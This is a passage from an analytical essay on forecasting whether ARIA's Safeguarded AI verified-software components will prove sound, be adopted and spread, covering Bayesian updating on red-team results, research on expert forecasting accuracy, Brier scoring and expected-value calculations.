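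People also make the mistake of estimating the third step as the chance of wide use in general, when they should assume that an operator has already adopted the component and consider what else would then probably be true. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that companies will want verified software. If they do, a sound component has a 55 per cent chance of adoption, and an adopted one has a 40 per cent chance of wide use. If they don't, the chances are 15 and 10 per cent. The averages are 35 and 25 per cent, the same as in the chain. But adoption is evidence that companies want such software, so it raises the chance that they do from 50 to 79 per cent. The figure for the third step should therefore be 34 per cent, which makes the overall chance of wide use about 8 per cent.

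The fourth question doesn't belong in the chain, because a regulator could require proofs after seeing Anthropic's work and never look at ARIA's. Suppose ARIA's component has a 6 per cent chance of being widely used, and the chance of a new rule is 30 per cent if it is and 4 per cent if it isn't. The total chance of a new rule is then 0.06 × 0.30 + 0.94 × 0.04, or about 6 per cent. About two thirds of that comes from cases where the component isn't widely used, so a new rule would be rather poor evidence of ARIA's influence.

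All these figures are for one typical project. If each of eight projects has a 25 per cent chance of being adopted, the expected number adopted is two. The chance that operators adopt at least one would be about 90 per cent if the projects were independent, but only 25 per cent if they all succeeded or failed together. The actual chance lies between these figures, because the projects share a director, a red team, the same generation of AI models and many of the same potential customers.

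### Updating in early 2027

ARIA's interim milestone is due in February or March 2027, after three sprints, and a forecaster should decide now what the results would mean.

Suppose the red team fails to break any of the first three components in 60 per cent of projects that will prove sound, and in 20 per cent of those that won't. A clean record at that stage is then three times as likely for a sound project as for an unsound one.

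The easiest way to update is with odds. A probability of 70 per cent means odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the first number by three gives 21 to 3, which is 21 chances in 24, or about 88 per cent. The rest of the chain follows:

| Evidence | Sound result | Adoption | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 70% | 25% | 6% |
| Clean red-team record | 88% | 31% | 8% |
| At least one successful attack | 54% | 19% | 5% |
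| An operator assigns its own engineer to a trial | 70% | 48% | 12% |

The third row uses the same assumptions, under which the red team successfully attacks 40 per cent of sound projects and 80 per cent of unsound ones. A successful attack therefore halves the odds that a project is sound. The penalty is moderate because a team that loses to the red team in November may have fixed its methods a year later.

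The last row assumes that operators assign an engineer to 40 per cent of the sound components they later adopt, but to only 10 per cent of those they don't. An assignment is therefore four times as likely if the operator will go on to adopt the component, so seeing one raises the probability of the second step from 35 to 68 per cent. Learning that a water company had assigned one engineer would raise the forecast of wide use more than three clean red-team reports would. Even certainty that the component was sound would raise that forecast only to 9 per cent.

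A ratio of three may also be too high for these red-team reports. If a strong team has a 20 per cent chance of finding an existing hole in a week, a project with a hole in each of the three components would still survive three attacks 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). If sound projects always survived, a clean record would be only about twice as likely for a sound project as for a flawed one, and an estimate of 70 per cent would rise to 82 per cent.

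If ARIA publishes nothing in February or March, the forecast should fall a little, because agencies are usually quicker to publish good news. It shouldn't fall much, because the reports might also be late because the teams are still fixing what the red team found.

### Which guess matters most

The estimates in the chain are also uncertain, so this table varies each one over a plausible range while keeping the other two fixed.

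| Estimate that changes | Range | Chance of adoption | Chance of wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound result | 50–90% | 18–32% | 4–8% |
| Adoption, if sound | 15–60% | 11–42% | 3–11% |
| Wider use, if adopted | 5–50% | 25% | 1–12% |

Doubling any of the three estimates doubles the chance of wide use, so the most important estimate is the one the forecaster knows least about. That is the last step when forecasting wide use, and whether operators will install sound software when forecasting adoption. The quality of the proofs matters least in both forecasts, although ARIA's reports will probably cover it in the most detail.

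The chance of wide use is 0.4 per cent if all three estimates are at the bottom of their ranges, and 27 per cent if all three are at the top. Talking to infrastructure operators would narrow that range more than reading more proofs.

### How well people forecast research

Most of the evidence here comes from replication studies, in which researchers repeat a published experiment to see whether they get the same result. Replications suit forecasters because their outcomes are fairly clear and don't take decades to arrive.

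Groups of experts are reasonably good at forecasting whether research findings will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which experts answered surveys and traded in prediction markets. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the price could be read as a probability. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73 per cent of 103 findings. The average survey answer was nearly as informative, with a correlation with the outcome of 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the market price. For Safeguarded AI, this suggests that emailing a dozen specialists and averaging their answers would be almost as good as setting up a market, and would take much less work.

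However, Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found that 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments in their own field no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often did worse. The scientists also consistently overestimated how well interventions work and how often published findings replicate.

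These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differed and a group's average can be accurate when most of its members are not. But Bowen gives a good reason to compare every expert forecast with a crude one. An expert who isn't more accurate than the crude forecast over many projects adds nothing to it. For adoption of ARIA's components, the crude forecast might be the Navy's 32 per cent multiplied by the 77 per cent for technical results, which is again 25 per cent.

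Averaging people's forecasts does not help if they know too little. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022), members of the public judged 89 studies, of which 36 had replicated. They were too optimistic, and the correlation between their average predictions and the results was slightly negative and not significant. They gave higher chances to studies they found accessible, but accessibility was a poor guide to replication. A public poll about verified software would probably have the same problem, since "protects millions of phones" is easier to understand than the assumptions behind a proof.

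*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, found that experts' answers also change substantially when the same question is worded differently. One precaution is to ask half the specialists for the chance of adoption by the end of 2028, and the other half for the year by which adoption is 50 per cent likely. If the first half say 60 per cent and the second half say 2032, the answers conflict and both should be given little weight.

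A bias is easier to correct when it always runs in the same direction. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) starts from the observation that meta-analyses, which combine many published studies, differ from large replications in a consistent direction. A meta-analysis may therefore still be useful to a forecaster who corrects it for selective publication and adjusts it for the conditions at each replication site. The adjustments to past rates above follow the same logic but rest on far less data.

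It is harder to say how optimistic project teams are about their own work. The behavioural scientists were overconfident about their field rather than about their own projects. ARPA-E extended its projects by half a year on average, which suggests that the original timetables were too short, though some extensions may have rewarded good work. ARIA could easily get direct evidence by asking each of the eight teams now for the chance that its component will pass the adoption test. If their answers averaged 60 per cent and operators adopted two of the eight components, ARIA would have some reason to discount teams' estimates in its next programme.

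Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold let the public post questions and answer them with probabilities. It is worth checking how many people contributed to a forecast, and exactly what would count as a yes, before using it. A precise-looking 40 per cent may be the opinion of five people about a question as vague as the one on "practical" cyber defence.

None of these studies is about whether companies install new software. Verification specialists probably know a good deal about which proofs are feasible, but they have no obvious advantage in predicting what a water company will buy, so it would be sensible to ask different people about the two steps.

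### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Take a project that proves sound but finds no users. The chain gave probabilities of 70, 25 and 6 per cent, so its scores are:

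- Sound result: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- Adoption: (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625
- Wider use: (0.06 − 0)² = 0.0036

The average is 0.05, which is very good. An enthusiast who had forecast 95, 80 and 50 per cent would have averaged 0.30, which is worse than answering 50 per cent to every question.

But if the project goes on to be widely used, the same forecasts give the chain an average of 0.51 and the enthusiast an average of 0.10. The chain gave wide use a 6 per cent chance, so even if its forecasts are sound, this outcome should happen about one time in 16. A single project therefore can't show which of the two is the better forecaster.

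Eight projects are too few to show reliably which of two forecasters is better. Suppose each project independently has a 25 per cent chance of being adopted, and one forecaster correctly says 25 per cent while another says 40. The second will get the better score if operators adopt three or more of the eight, which will happen about a third of the time. With 100 projects, the second would get the better score less than 5 per cent of the time.

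The outcomes of ARIA's projects are not independent. If a new AI model makes proofs trivial in 2027, all eight teams will benefit, and an optimist could make eight correct forecasts from one correct judgement. Forecasters who want to measure their skill should therefore forecast other programmes too, including DARPA's PROVERS and ANSR, and keep a record for years.

### Adding value to probability

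A project with a 6 per cent chance of wide use can still be worth funding if wide use would be valuable enough. All the values in the table below are invented, and they already allow for how much sooner the result came and for ARIA's share of the credit.

| Outcome for one project | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adoption | 75.5% | £0 | £0 |
| Adoption, but not wide use | 18.4% | £2m | £0.4m |
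| Ordinary wide use | 5.8% | £40m | £2.3m |
| Transformative wide use | 0.3% | £2bn | £6m |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **£8.7m** |

The project costs about £3m, so on these figures it is well worth funding, even though the most likely outcome is that no operator adopts the component. More than two thirds of the expected value comes from an outcome with a 0.3% chance of happening.

The 0.3 per cent has some basis, because six of the 124 DARPA products on Richardson's list were disruptive, or about one in 20, and applying that rate to a 6 per cent chance of wide use gives 0.3 per cent. The £2bn is also not absurd, since Ammann is looking for applications that would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature, and that benefit could last several years. However, the list covers forty years and includes the internet, so the one-in-20 rate may be too high for a 15-month software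 project.

The decision depends heavily on the chance of a transformative result. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the total falls to £4.7m. If it is zero, the total is £2.7m, slightly less than the project costs.

The Brier score barely helps in choosing between these figures. When no transformative result appears, a forecast of 0.3 per cent scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. That difference is too small to detect in any real track record, yet it changes the value of the project by £4m. ARIA cannot wait for the evidence either, because an agency that funded eight such projects every year would expect one transformative result about every 40 years at the higher rate and every 125 years at the lower one.

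Forecasters should therefore give the total both with and without the rarest outcome, here £8.7m and £2.7m. If the project were worth its cost without that outcome, funding it would be an easy choice. Because it isn't, ARIA would need to explain how the component could spread to millions of machines, and critics could then check whether each step was plausible.
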